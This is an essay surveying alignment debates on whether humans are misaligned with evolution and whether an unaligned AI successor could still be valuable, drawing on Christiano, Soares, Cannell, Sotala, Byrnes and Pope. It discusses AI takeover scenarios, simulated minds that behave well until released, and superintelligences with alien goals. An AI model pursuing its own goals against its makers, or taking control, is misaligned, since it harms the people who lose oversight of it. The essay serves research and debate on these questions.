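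The objection is right that people can only approve of a successor by some standard of their own. But it doesn't rule out valuable unaligned AIs, because a successor can meet that standard without trying to please anyone and without sharing all of our goals. Such a successor would still be misaligned in the sense the hopeful argument requires. The objection does limit how useful the thought experiment is, though. If a good successor has to come from a process that roughly copies human values, as another commenter believed, then looking for one is a kind of alignment work with a looser target.

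Other readers thought the test of niceness would be too hard to carry out. A civilization can use only part of its computing power to simulate another in full, so the simulated civilization has less computing power, and any civilization it simulates has less still. A chain of perfect simulations would therefore pass control only to smaller and smaller civilizations. To avoid this, the testers would have to predict what aliens would do without simulating them all the way through the decision. One commenter thought this might be about as difficult as alignment, given how little anyone knows about alien societies.

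Christiano was more optimistic. Anyone able to rerun evolution could do a great many experiments, putting individuals and groups in different situations to see how they behaved, and perhaps recruiting some of the aliens to explain the rest. If the aliens' decision depended on the result of some huge computation, the testers could show them a made-up result, which would take little more computation than simulating the aliens' brains. He thought producing the aliens would be the incredibly difficult part. His answer works better for honest aliens than for aliens who guess they are in a simulation and behave well until somebody lets them out.

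Suffering can make a successor worse than no successor at all. A commenter with strongly suffering-focused views quoted a paper he had co-written, which argued that pain may be the simplest way to guide an agent's behaviour, given how widespread it is among animals. An AI indifferent to suffering might therefore create vast numbers of worker minds that could feel pain, if such minds did the job most efficiently. Humans evolved empathy for reasons that may not apply to a single dominant AI with no equals to deal with.

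Suppose the successor has probability *q* of being as good as an aligned AI, worth 1, and otherwise creates an equally bad future, worth −1. Its expected value is *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1, which reaches 0.9 only when *q* is 0.95. If the bad outcome were an empty future, worth 0, a *q* of 0.9 would be enough. Christiano doesn't estimate how likely such suffering is, but he urges compassion wherever people are unsure whether they are causing morally relevant suffering.

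One reader thought Christiano judged paperclip maximizers too harshly, arguing that human descendants a million years from now won't share our values anyway, so a paperclip maximizer might be only slightly worse than the result of ordinary changes in values. Another replied that the deepest human desires are old and stable, and that people mostly change how they pursue them. Christiano said he had met the relaxed view of paperclip maximizers only a few times. He thought most people with hopeful intuitions believed that an AI was unlikely to want paperclips.

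### The 2023 essay and Christiano's later remarks

*Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* (2023), written by a human working with several versions of GPT-3 and GPT-4, re-examines the post. The essay points out how much depends on the word "nice", which is hard to define even between human cultures. GPT-4's definition included kindness, fairness, honesty and humility. These are the virtues of mortal, social animals who need one another, and a civilization without them might not be worthless. The essay also observes that the simulated creatures would probably feel pain, and that the suffering would multiply if they ran their own simulations. This is a serious drawback of the scheme, because a faithful rerun of evolution would include the parasitic wasps and starving elephants as well as the civilization at the end.

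Christiano has continued to show concern for minds that evolve separately from ours. In a later podcast appearance, described by 80,000 Hours, he discussed what message humanity could leave for intelligent life that might evolve on Earth millions of years after humans die out. He suggested asking what we would send back to the year 1700 to make history go better. Leaving such a message is much easier to justify than handing the world over to AI, because humans would no longer need the world by the time the message was read.

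He later sounded less hopeful about unaligned AI. He told Filan (2021) that if people got alignment as wrong as possible, the future would lose close to 100 percent of its potential value, though it probably wouldn't be quite as bad as a barren Earth. That estimate is for the worst kind of failure, so it doesn't directly contradict his earlier guess of 25 percent for unaligned AI in general. He also worried about humanity's values going astray with no outsider to correct them. A society that takes a bad path ends up happy with where it is, because its values have changed along the way.

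In 2023, Christiano told Patel in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* that he did not want to hand the world to "some random AI". He meant a system shaped by web text and by what made money, built by engineers who had given no thought to choosing humanity's heirs. If most humans wanted machines to replace them, he would consider that position legitimate, though complicated. But he thought most people were nowhere near wanting it, and he would be unhappy if a single AI company made the decision.

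Even a hundred years would probably be too soon for him. He likes humans better now than 500 years ago, and better then than 5,000 years earlier. He thinks most of what is good about humanity is its chance to keep thinking and improving. He would rather build AI in a way that preserves this gradual process than choose a successor now.

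## From 2022: are humans misaligned with evolution at all?

The hopeful argument assumes that humans are misaligned with evolution. Writers on AI began to debate whether they are in earnest after Nate Soares made the human case central to a warning in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), the essay about apes whose descendants invent condoms. He uses "sharp left turn" to name the point at which AI systems start to work very well far outside their training and, he expects, stop being aligned. Humans landed on the Moon even though evolution had never selected them for rocket engineering. Their abilities carried over to new surroundings, but much of their ancestors' gene-spreading behaviour did not.

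Yudkowsky gave a reason for this difference in another 2022 post, *AGI Ruin*. A creature with false beliefs makes wrong predictions in any environment, so there is always some pressure towards accurate beliefs. But when a desire stops leading to children, only further selection can correct it, and selection is slow.

Soares's other post, *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), separates two claims that people had conflated. The first, which he hopes is uncontroversial, is that people don't literally optimize for fitness and regularly trade it off against other things they value. He imagines someone offering to replace your enjoyment of scenery and art with a mechanism that guides you more efficiently to safe places with plenty of food. If losing your taste for art would put off potential mates, the offer includes just enough extra attractiveness to compensate. A fitness maximizer would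 accept, but Soares wouldn't, and he doubts that people who refuse are worried about having fewer descendants. He also asks whether parents would think almost everything of value had been lost if their children moved to silicon and no longer had genomes.

Second, Soares claims that the future would not be very good if an AI's goals included goodness only in the way that human goals include fitness. He argues that goals which go together in ordinary conditions tend to diverge when a powerful agent pursues one of them to an extreme. This is his reply to the hope that an AI could care about friendship and art alongside some alien goals, much as most people care about having children, which is fairly close to fitness.

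How bad this would be depends on how the AI weighs its goals. Suppose it gets 1 point for each galaxy it devotes to things humans value and 2 points for each galaxy it devotes to another goal. It will devote every galaxy to the other goal. If the points instead grow with the square root of the number of galaxies, it will maximize √*g* + 2√*w*, where *g* is the share of galaxies devoted to things humans value and *w* is the rest. The best choice is *w* = 4*g*, so a fifth of the galaxies go to things humans value. Humans do spend part of their effort on raising children, but we can't tell from that which kind of weighing an AI would use.

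The hopeful argument needs only the first claim. The second counts against its conclusion if we judge the future by human standards.

### Counting copies

The case that humans are aligned with evolution starts from how many of them there are. Jacob Cannell, who is the Jacob in the dialogue on human misalignment, made this case in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* in 2023. He scores a species by how many copies of its genes exist. Extinction scores 0, a typical great ape species scores 1, and humans score more than 10,000. (With about 8.2 billion people alive, this implies that a typical great ape species would number fewer than 820,000.) The disaster people fear from AI would reduce its makers' score to zero, but the corresponding score rose enormously when selection produced human brains.

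Cannell compares Soares to an engineer who criticizes one part of a design and ignores how well the whole works. Selection relied on many overlapping drives, each of which can fail in many individuals, rather than on an explicit desire for fitness, which might have worked badly. Some people do seem to want descendants as an end in itself. Cannell mentions nobles obsessed with their bloodlines, and men who risk long prison sentences to father children through sperm donation. If the other drives failed too often, genes that encouraged this behaviour would become more common.

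He also argues that if intelligence often led species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of dinosaur or elephant civilizations whose builders had died out, and we have found none. He concedes that we wouldn't be here to ask if this had happened to our own ancestors. But the lack of ruins is weak evidence, because we would also find none if no other species had become intelligent enough to build cities.

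In the comments, a reader called TekhneMakre, who later became the other participant in the dialogue, objected that Cannell was counting the wrong thing, because selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals. Suppose each copy of a gene slightly reduces its carrier's reproduction but slightly increases reproduction for everyone in the species, including the carrier. The species would be larger if everyone had the gene, but selection would remove it.

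Another commenter on Cannell's post described a hypothetical gene that spreads to everyone while reducing the population from a million to 10, which makes relative frequency look like the wrong measure. If the gene started at 0.1 percent, it had 2,000 copies, because each person carries two copies of every gene. It ends with 20. Its relative frequency has risen a thousandfold, to 100 percent, while its number of copies has fallen by 99 percent. The commenter pointed out that people would ordinarily call this an evolutionary failure. Cannell replied to TekhneMakre that selection also works between groups and species, so it can select against genes that ruin the populations they live in.

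TekhneMakre has the better case on what shaped human brains, because most of that selection took place between rival genes within the species. A large population may be a by-product. Other ways of counting give other answers. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* discusses how evolution also made bacteria and trees, which arguably account for more of life than humans do. A commenter on Cannell's post proposed counting total body mass, which puts cattle ahead of humans because humans breed them for food.

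The two took the argument further in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* Cannell argues there that people have spent thousands of years changing the world to suit what human brains want, and the result scores very high on fitness. He concludes that any difference between what brains want and what increases fitness can't have done much damage.

TekhneMakre answered that this confuses what people want with what they currently find useful. Technology gives people power, which helps with almost any goal. For now, a more powerful humanity also has more copies of its DNA. To find out what people really want, one should look at what they do once they no longer need something as a means to an end. Many couples who could raise a child have sex while avoiding pregnancy, and few men are keen to donate sperm. Yet a man who fathers 100 children by donation passes on the equivalent of 50 full sets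 of his genes, since each child carries half. Pregnancies are limited, so not every man could do this, but far more would try if people were fitness maximizers.

Cannell thought that calling human success temporary was circular, because it assumes the disaster that the analogy is supposed to make us expect. TekhneMakre replied that people's stated intentions are evidence available now. TekhneMakre hopes to end the era in which DNA copies itself, and is repelled by the idea of a humanity made up entirely of copies of TekhneMakre.

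In the dialogue, Cannell also imagines one medieval person taking over the world with magic, as a single AI might with technology. He thinks there is a 50 to 90 percent chance that the resulting world would still score reasonably well on fitness. That leaves a 10 to 50 percent chance that it would not, which weakens the reassurance. He doesn't expect one AI to take over, but his confidence depends on that forecast as well as on human history.

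### What the population figures show

One person replying to Cannell, in *Evolution has succeeded at aligning homo sapiens brains to date*, asks whether human drives work only in an environment sufficiently like the ancestral one. Population statistics partly answer this. Historical estimates collected by the US Census Bureau put the world's population at 1 to 10 million in 10,000 BC. According to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, it was about 2.5 billion in 1950 and 8.2 billion in 2024.

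These numbers support Cannell's argument. The human population grew hugely even though farming, cities and modern medicine were all very different from life on the savanna. But population growth raises the number of copies of nearly every human gene, so it doesn't show which genes became more common relative to their rivals. It also doesn't show what people were aiming at, since a couple in 1950 who wanted two children might have had five because they lacked reliable contraception.

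The fall in fertility supports Soares's position. The UN puts the world average at about 5 births per woman in 1950, 3.3 in 1990 and 2.3 in 2024. Birth rates fell while people were getting richer and better able to keep children alive, which is hard to explain if they were trying to have as many descendants as possible. Some of the fall is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because when fewer children die, parents need fewer births to end up with the same number of adult children, and a child with fewer siblings may get more food and schooling.

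More than half of the 237 countries and areas in the UN's data have fertility below replacement, the level at which a population would eventually hold steady without migration (about 2.1 births per woman in most places). Statistics Korea reported a rate of 0.72 for South Korea in 2023. If that continued, each generation would be about a third as large as the one before (0.72/2.1 ≈ 0.34), and the great-grandchildren's generation would be about 4 percent as large as today's. Such low fertility is the clearest sign that human drives might lead to low fitness in a rich technological society.

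Humanity won't necessarily dwindle away. The UN projects that the world's population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and be only slightly lower in 2100. A commenter on Cannell's post argued that groups with more children will inherit the world, and that people may evolve to want children more. Another replied that culture and technology now change much faster than genes, so selection may not have time to catch up. The roughly eighty years to 2100 span only about three generations, and current statistics can't settle which commenter is right.

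### Fitness as a measure of selection

Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, questions whether there was ever a single objective for humans to depart from. He imagines breeding moths to be lighter, with one gene that comes in a light version and a dark version. He starts with 100 moths: 36 have two light copies, 48 have one of each, and 16 have two dark copies. All of the first group look light enough to him, as do three quarters of the second and half of the third, and he breeds only those. If each breeding moth contributes 100 copies to the next generation, the numbers are:

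- The light version goes from 120 copies to 5,400, so its fitness is 5,400/120 = 45.
- The dark version goes from 80 copies to 2,600, so its fitness is 2,600/80 = 32.5.

Sotala was selecting for light moths, not for fitness, and the two fitness values only measure how strongly his choices favoured one version over the other. The equations are the same if birds do the selecting. In England, light moths did better until factories blackened the cities. Dark moths then did better until the air became cleaner, when the light ones took over again. On Sotala's account, selection favoured first one colour and then the other, and "fitness" is the name for whatever advantage a colour had at the time.

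Selection also doesn't reliably raise fitness. Sotala describes a textbook case in which some fruit bushes evolve trunks and overshadow their neighbours. The trees take over, but then they shade one another, and growing wood leaves them less energy for fruit. The average plant now has fewer offspring than the bushes had. *Concepts of fitness and selection* supports part of his view. It compares four definitions of fitness and argues that each can be used to measure the intensity of selection, which would explain why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

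A reader of Sotala's post objected that the breeder, unlike the birds, could have picked his favourite colour at random, and his choice would then have determined the moths' fitness. In nature, where nobody picks a colour, dark moths spread in the sooty cities because they survived there, and light moths spread elsewhere for the same reason. The favoured colour changed, but in each case it helped the moths survive and reproduce.

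I think the objection succeeds for the purposes of the analogy. "Selected for fitness" is a reasonable summary of what the favoured traits had in common, even if fitness isn't a target in the way light wings were for Sotala. His argument is still useful against a stronger reading of the analogy, in which selection had one plan for humans and they abandoned it.

Sotala also argues that people have mostly kept the desires that selection gave them. People limited their families long before the pill, whereas Yudkowsky's version of the warning treats contraception as part of a sudden break. Drawing on the book *The Anthropology of Childhood*, Sotala reports that the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, researchers found that 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers have to carry and feed small children on the move, so they tend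 to want fewer than farmers, who can put children to work. Sotala thinks people have always weighed children against other things, and that modern conditions have shifted the balance. Most people still have or want children; in a 2022 study he cites, 22 percent of respondents neither had nor wanted them.

On this account, selection favoured caring about one's children, along with many other desires, and people still care about their children. Sotala takes this as weak evidence that an AI trained consistently towards one thing would go on wanting it. His critic accepted that the drives are old, but argued that they now have different effects, such as fewer children. Sotala agreed, and said he was rejecting only the stronger claim that human behaviour has become completely divorced from what selection favoured. The hopeful argument still works with the weaker claim, provided its proponents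 don't describe humans as having abandoned their original goals.

### Genes, traits and people

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a post criticising Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, argues that the usual warning relies on the wrong meaning of "gene". The word can mean a stretch of DNA or a unit of heredity, something that makes offspring resemble their parents. The post says that selection works on the second. If selection favoured DNA molecules as such, an animal could do well by storing several spare copies of its genome in every cell, with little downside. Animals generally don't, because spare copies produce no additional animals with the same traits.

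Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people might care about passing on some of their traits but hardly care about genes. According to the post, passing on inherited traits is the same as spreading one's genes. Since most people want there to be many people like themselves in the future, the post counts humans as somewhat aligned with evolution.

The correction about molecules seems right, but it supports a weaker conclusion than this. Wanting humanity to continue isn't the same as wanting one's own inherited traits to become more common than other people's. Someone who adopts a child and raises her to love music has passed on something they care about, even though this may not add to their fitness. People who hope humanity has a long future also rarely mind whether its descendants come from their cousins or from strangers.

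The post has a better argument for doubting the warning drawn from humans' failure to want genetic fitness. Selection shapes a genome, which has to build a brain that will then learn for decades in surroundings nobody can predict. A genome of reasonable size may be unable to guarantee that every adult will want something as abstract as genetic fitness. If so, the failure isn't surprising, and AI developers may have an easier task because they adjust the network itself, though how closely their methods resemble selection is a further question. This doesn't weaken the hopeful argument, whose only premise from biology is what humans want.

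The post also suggests that stronger reproductive drives might have left humans with a smaller population, because people busy with other things built the industrial societies that supported billions. A commenter thought this was impossible to test and preferred to look at births. By that measure, the commenter thought humans do far better than chance but far worse than they could, and that whether to call this aligned is a matter of interpretation. The author agreed that the industrial argument was the most speculative in the post.

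### Minds without DNA

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also works on neuroscience, reviewed the dispute in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* in January 2025. He replaces evolution with a fictional designer called Ev, who made humans 100,000 years ago. She wanted each of them to have about as much inclusive genetic fitness as possible, given how everyone else behaved. She gave them a powerful ability to learn and drives such as an aversion to injury and a liking for sweet food, and tested the design in Africa as it was then. Then she left them alone until 2025.

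Byrnes agrees with Sotala that the drives are still there, but he thinks Ev would be astonished. People explore video games instead of their surroundings, and take drugs to change the hunger and attention she designed. It made little difference in her test environment that nobody wanted fitness for its own sake, but it began to matter much more when people could remake their environment. Byrnes expects the next 100,000 years to surprise her even more.

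Whether Ev would be pleased is a different question. Suppose that 8 billion people copy their minds into computers over the next few centuries and their bodies die. Each copy makes 100 more, and the resulting 800 billion minds spread to other stars. No human DNA is left. Byrnes considers similar cases, including one in which people replace their DNA with an artificial molecule, and says it is silly to ask how Ev would feel about them. She is a fictional character, and any of several goals would have led her to design the same ancient humans.

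The same difficulty arises for real natural selection. Until now, DNA, inherited traits and surviving people have nearly always gone together, so we cannot tell from history which one to follow when they separate.

| What we count | Today | After people abandon DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of human DNA | Very many | None |
| A gene's share of the human gene pool | Different for each gene | Undefined, since there is no pool |
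| Inherited traits, whatever carries them | Very many | Very many, if the copies pass on human traits |
| Desires that selection favoured | Mostly still present | Present until people edit them out |
| Anything human that continues to exist | A good deal | Far more |

The bottom row is close to Katja Grace's view in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024). She thinks selection in the broadest sense favours whatever tends to exist, from genes to ideas to rocks at the bottom of mountains. By this standard, humanity may be doing astonishingly well because it has a decent chance of spreading through the galaxies, although she also sees a large risk that it will destroy itself.

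Commenters objected that selection between individuals doesn't work this way and can drive a group to extinction. Another commenter said that surviving and colonizing the galaxy would help with almost any goal, so it is unsurprising that humans want to do both. An AI that wanted only paperclips would also do well by Grace's standard. If lasting is enough for alignment, nearly every powerful agent is aligned with evolution, and we learn nothing about what an agent wants by calling it aligned.

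The people in the example may have copied themselves to avoid dying, or to stay with friends who had already moved. They didn't do it to help their genes or to satisfy a broad principle of existence. Their motives are the same in every row, even though the verdict on the outcome depends on the measure.

### What this does to the hopeful argument

If humans wanted what selection favoured, the hopeful argument would lose its only example. Human lives would show only that creatures that share their maker's objective can live well, which is not in dispute. Partial alignment poses a harder problem for the argument. Love of one's children is among the best things in human life and also among the desires closest to fitness. If much of the value of human lives came from desires like that, the human case would offer less reason for optimism about AIs whose goals were further from what their makers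 intended.

Humans can still be an example of misalignment despite Cannell's argument from numbers, because an agent can be misaligned in its final goals and still do a great deal for an objective it doesn't share. But the argument changes what the example shows. Humans have so far pursued their own ends while making vast numbers of copies of their genes. The AI equivalent would be AIs that wanted other things but still served human purposes very well. Most people would be glad of such AIs whether or not the AIs' own lives had any value. People worry about an AI that takes over and leaves human purposes entirely unserved, and humans have not done the equivalent to their genes. On one way of counting, they would do so if they gave up DNA.

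If selection has no objective, not even one we assign to it as a convenient summary, then "misaligned but valuable" doesn't describe humans, and the argument would need a different term. TekhneMakre offers one, calling an agent "selection-misaligned" if a process strongly favoured one thing but produced an agent that tries to achieve another. Humans fit this description well enough. They are not "values-misaligned", a term TekhneMakre reserves for agents that trample on the goals of the agent that made them, because evolution isn't an agent.

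That version seems to me to hold up against every argument in this dispute. Selection favoured traits that spread genes, people want many things besides spreading their genes, and their lives are worth living. But humans can be an example of only the first of TekhneMakre's two senses of misalignment, while a misaligned AI would probably be misaligned in both, since the people who built it would have goals of their own that it could thwart.

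## From 2022: does the human case support the conclusion, or assume it?

Even if humans are misaligned with evolution, it isn't clear how much we can learn from them about other misaligned minds. Most writers on AI alignment took the human case as a warning, but in 2022 the alignment researcher Quintin Pope drew a more hopeful lesson from it.

An inner alignment failure occurs when a process rewards one thing and the agent it produces ends up wanting another. Human values came out of such a failure, and only humans are known to have them, so Pope concluded that inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe ever to have generated human values. He admitted that he was being a little sarcastic, and he still thought such failures could be dangerous. But he thought it odd for people who want AIs to have human values to put all their effort into preventing the one thing that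 has produced such values before. He wanted researchers to find out which failures lead to which values, and then to arrange for an AI to fail in a way that humans could live with.

Pope counts two failures in the human case. People don't pursue inclusive genetic fitness, and they don't simply pursue the activity of their brains' reward system either, since most would refuse to spend their lives with an electrode stimulating it. He thinks this explains some features of human values that otherwise look arbitrary. Someone who has spent years around dogs has brain circuits for dealing with them, which influence what the person wants. That person would object to a future without dogs, even if something supposedly better replaced them.

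On this view, human values result from a kind of bargaining among many fairly simple parts of the brain. They therefore needn't be exactly right in every detail, though Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile might suggest they must be. A colleague of Pope's imagined a version of you who grew up finding scuttling spiders as rewarding as you find small fluffy animals. The two of you could probably agree to have bunnies in one part of the galaxy and spiders in another.

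Pope wants a failure that somebody has understood and chosen, so his argument differs somewhat from the hopeful argument, which is about AIs that miss their makers' goals by accident.

### Running the process again

A reader replied that selection produced human values only by accident. A gun that has fired one bullet can probably fire another, but that is no reason to expect the second bullet to hit the first. Running the process again might therefore produce different values, which could be worthless by our standards.

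The same reader suspected that many sets of values would do about equally well under the conditions in which humans evolved. Two species might cooperate equally well and leave equally many descendants, yet a world arranged entirely to one species' liking might contain almost nothing the other cared about. Small early differences would also grow, because intelligent creatures remake their surroundings and then adapt to the changes. The reader wondered about testing this by running a toy model of evolution twice and checking how much the inhabitants of the first run approved of the world produced by the second. Current models are probably too simple for the result to mean much.

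Pope expected a human-like learning process to favour variety. The reader agreed that an interesting world might be easy to get, but thought the kinds of variety people appreciate would be much harder. A world can be complex, unpredictable and well worth studying from outside without containing anything good.

Pope's colleague answered that neither of them proposed to imitate evolution and hope for the best. They were looking for a theory of how human values form, and a correct theory would show which parts of the process matter and which a developer could leave out. That is a fair answer for people trying to build an aligned AI, but it makes any optimism depend on the theory. One failure having produced human values adds little reason for optimism, and without such a theory the reader's objection stands.

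Pope also had a statistical argument. If the way humans form values were just one unusual possibility among a vast number, we would be very unlikely to have it. If it is what usually happens when a simple learner meets a fairly complicated set of rewards, we should expect to have it. The fact that we have it therefore seems to favour the second view. However, people would have called their way of forming values "human" whatever it was, and they could always have remarked on how improbable it was. Any winning lottery number is also improbable, but it suggests a rigged draw only to someone who had picked out that number beforehand.

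### The charge of circularity

A similar problem affects the premise that human lives are valuable. People judge their lives by standards such as love, friendship, discovery and pleasure, which they have because of the particular way selection missed its target. Creatures with other values would judge their lives by other standards and would probably be satisfied too. Yudkowsky imagined, for example, a paperclip-loving species that is grateful for its own evolution. Critics therefore say that the hopeful argument assumes its conclusion, because if nearly every species approves of how it turned out, our own approval is very weak evidence that human lives are valuable.

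Some illustrative numbers show how little. Let *H* be the claim that minds which miss their targets usually have valuable lives, and suppose someone gives *H* a probability of 20 percent before considering humans. The evidence is that a species approves of its own outcome. Say this has a probability of 0.95 if *H* is true and 0.90 if *H* is false, which leaves a little room for species that loathe themselves. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

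P(*H* | approval) = (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.90) = 0.19/0.91 ≈ 0.21

The human case raises the probability from 20 percent to about 21 percent. The exact figures don't matter much, because evidence that is almost as likely when a claim is false as when it is true supports the claim only weakly.

The charge of circularity applies even if someone is completely certain that human lives are valuable, because they still have to explain why other misses should turn out well by the same standards. Dale and Saad discuss a separate challenge, evolutionary debunking arguments, which hold that natural selection shaped at least some of our values in a way that makes them epistemically defective, so we shouldn't trust them as they stand. Philosophers have debated these arguments for about two decades. If one of them undermined our confidence that human lives are valuable, the hopeful argument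 would lose a premise.

The charge of circularity doesn't weaken the hopeful argument when humanity serves only as a counterexample, because a counterexample needs just one valuable case, however people came to value it. Circularity becomes a problem when someone uses the human case to estimate how often other misaligned minds would live well.

### A standard that doesn't depend on approval

Defenders of the hopeful argument can try to repair it by using a standard other than humans' approval of themselves. One candidate is felt well-being, meaning whether a life feels good to the one living it. This differs from self-approval, because a baby can feel content without having any opinion about human civilization, and a machine might praise its own civilization without feeling anything.

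Suppose that evolved creatures have felt well-being with probability 0.8 if *H* is true and only 0.1 if it is false. Then the human case is much better evidence:

P(*H* | felt well-being) = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16/0.24 ≈ 0.67

A single example can raise the probability from 20 to 67 percent only because these numbers make felt well-being eight times as likely under one view as under the other. Someone who thought felt well-being was fairly common under both views, and used 0.6 instead of 0.1, would end up at 25 percent.

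Critics may object that humans chose this standard too. Yudkowsky lists caring about sentient beings among the requirements that exist in human brains, and a paperclip-loving species might see no point in asking whether anybody felt well. But people can't make a species meet the standard just by approving of that species, and a self-satisfied civilization without feelings would fail it. So the repair escapes the original charge, at least for readers who already think felt well-being matters.

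It is harder to apply the standard without relying on approval again. Researchers who study well-being mostly have to ask people how satisfied they are, and people might say they are satisfied because selection favoured ancestors who could put up with their circumstances. Felt experience also includes pain, which Huxley thought reached its highest level in civilized humans. The probabilities in the repair assume that human experience is good on balance, which the existence of pleasure alone cannot establish.

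Another difficulty is observer selection, which occurs when the evidence people find depends on their being there to find it. Cannell allowed for it when he discussed the absence of ruins from dinosaur cities.

Suppose only creatures with felt well-being ask whether missing one's target leads to a good life. Then everyone who asks will find felt well-being in their own species, whether such species are common or rare. Given that someone is asking, the evidence has a probability of 1 whether or not *H* is true, so the estimate falls from 67 percent back to 20 percent.

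How far the estimate falls depends on how many planets intelligence evolved on. If it evolved on only one, the existence of anybody to ask the question would itself be evidence for *H*, and the estimate would stay at 67 percent. If it evolved independently on ten, at least one would almost certainly produce somebody to ask if *H* were true. The chance would still be 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65 if *H* were false, so the probability of *H* would be about 28 percent. With a hundred planets, somebody would almost certainly ask either way, and the estimate would return to 20 percent. Some philosophers instead give a hypothesis more weight in proportion to how many observers like us it predicts. Under their rule, the factor of eight and the 67 percent stay the same however many planets there are. Philosophers have not settled which rule is right.

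The other assumption is that only creatures with felt well-being would ask whether life is worth living. Language models can already write about this question, though they learned it from people, and hardly anybody takes their writing as proof that they feel well or badly. Suppose there are many planets, and creatures without felt well-being are half as likely to ask as creatures with it. Then about 89 percent of the species that ask would have felt well-being if *H* were true, compared with about 18 percent if *H* were false, and finding it in our own case would raise the probability of *H* to about 55 percent. Observer selection removes all of the evidence only if creatures without felt well-being never ask.

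### What AI training may leave out

The 67 percent figure would be an estimate for minds made by natural selection, not for AIs. Suppose somebody accepts it but sees only a 30 percent chance that AI training resembles selection in the ways that matter, and uses the original 20 percent if it doesn't. Their estimate for AIs is 0.3 × 0.67 + 0.7 × 0.2 ≈ 0.34. The dispute is then about whether 30 percent is too low or too high.

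Yudkowsky and Soares would put it lower, because they trace human empathy to a shortcut available only to creatures that predict others whose brains are like their own. In the web material for *If Anyone Builds It* (2025), they point out that an AI has no toes to stub, and that it can't predict what people find funny by starting from what it finds funny itself.

They add that the shortcut might have been unnecessary even for animals. Aliens who became good at mathematics before they formed large groups might have evolved to favour each individual according to their exact relatedness, such as 50 percent or 12.5 percent. They might then make alliances based on explicit understandings and never develop a warmth that could extend to anybody. Aliens with ant-like family structures might not need a general sense of friendship.

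Yudkowsky and Soares compare human kindness to the blood in a human arm. A robot arm works with metal and electricity, though somebody who had seen only living arms might expect it to need blood too. Likewise, an AI might do by other means whatever people do with the help of empathy. A critic of Pope made a similar point about pride, guessing that image generators make beautiful pictures without anything like the pride human illustrators take in their craft. Before the generators existed, it might have seemed safe to predict that anything able to make such pictures would take pride in them too.

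These comparisons show that a useful ability can come without the feelings that accompany it in humans. They don't show that it must. Some other route might lead to concern for others, but it would need a cause, and Yudkowsky and Soares see none in training for prediction and problem-solving. (Whether an AI might be at least slightly kind towards humans is a dispute of its own.)

Yudkowsky and Soares think culture makes the human outcome even more of an accident. As they read history, Christian universalism, the belief that God made all people and that all are equal in heaven, played an important part in mostly ending slavery. They would like to believe that humanity could have got there without it, but they don't think it happened that way. They conclude that people can't expect good results from raising an AI like a child, because a different kind of mind would respond differently to the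 same upbringing. History happened only once, so nobody can check what people would have believed without Christianity. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are even partly right, a re-run of human evolution might go wrong at the cultural stage even if it went right at the biological one.

### Whether there would be anyone to benefit

Felt well-being requires someone to feel it. *Losing the Future*, another page of the material for the book, argues that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) might fill the reachable universe and leave nothing happy in it, and perhaps nothing conscious.

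Yudkowsky and Soares guess that the most efficient kinds of thinking don't require consciousness. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, for example, worked by estimating its chances of winning, and giving it pleasure and pain instead would not have improved its play. They also point out that many enthusiasts in the 2000s and 2010s insisted that the only realistic way to build AI was to copy a human brain neuron by neuron, which turned out to be wrong. In their experience, people who learn more about how thinking works usually find more ways of doing it.

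If that is right, consciousness will be common in the distant future only if something wants it to be. An AI that wasn't conscious to begin with would have little reason to add consciousness. A conscious AI might remove its own consciousness if it got in the way of other goals and the AI didn't value it for its own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if forced to make up a number, they would guess there is "significantly less than a 50 percent chance" that a superintelligence would care about consciousness. They think it is even less likely that a superintelligence would care about happy experiences in particular.

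Their guess leaves more room for hope than the page's tone suggests. A chance of twenty or thirty percent would fit their wording, and they say they wouldn't be shocked to be wrong. Pleasure and consciousness might be simple solutions to problems that many minds face, so gradient descent could find them, though it probably wouldn't find a sense of humour. They also say they don't know whether the most efficient kind of reflection is conscious. If it is, an AI that cared only about its work might have experiences as a side effect, much as early animals did.

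Even if an AI valued happiness, Yudkowsky and Soares might not welcome the result. They imagine galaxies full of copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, each at maximum pleasure forever, and call this a tragedy compared with a varied future of people who care about one another. This makes the repair based on felt well-being awkward to defend, because those brains would pass its test perfectly. Anyone who thinks they would still be missing something important has to appeal to friendship, variety and other human standards, and so faces the charge of circularity again.

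### A lifetime as the better comparison

In August 2022 Pope argued that evolution is a bad analogy for how an AI's goals will form, and that people should look instead at how a human learns within one lifetime. Selection could affect people's values only through the genes that build their brains, whereas gradient descent changes the neural network directly, much as learning changes a brain. A genome also has far fewer adjustable parts than either a brain or a modern neural network. Pope later discussed the within-lifetime approach with Filan.

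There is more evidence about lifetimes as well. Human evolution happened once, long ago, under conditions nobody can reconstruct in detail, whereas billions of people are learning what to value right now and researchers can watch them do it. In assessing how an AI's goals would relate to what its training rewards, Pope gave roughly 60 percent of the weight to human learning, 4 percent to evolution and the remaining 36 percent to other evidence, including economics and current machine learning. (He said afterwards that he had shifted a good deal of weight to results from machine learning.)

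Pope doesn't claim that people are aligned with their rewards. Most people wouldn't press a button that gave them the greatest possible stimulation of the brain's reward system but killed a member of their family. They would act on the attachments they had already formed, which in his view have much in common with what they found rewarding while growing up. Someone who has always loved dogs is unlikely to wipe them out if they become very powerful.

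If Pope is right, the original hopeful argument loses most of its relevance to AI, because it relies on the comparison he gives 4 percent. A new version could instead use the billions of people who have missed what their reward systems would score most highly, many of whom live well. They seem to be a far larger sample than one run of evolution.

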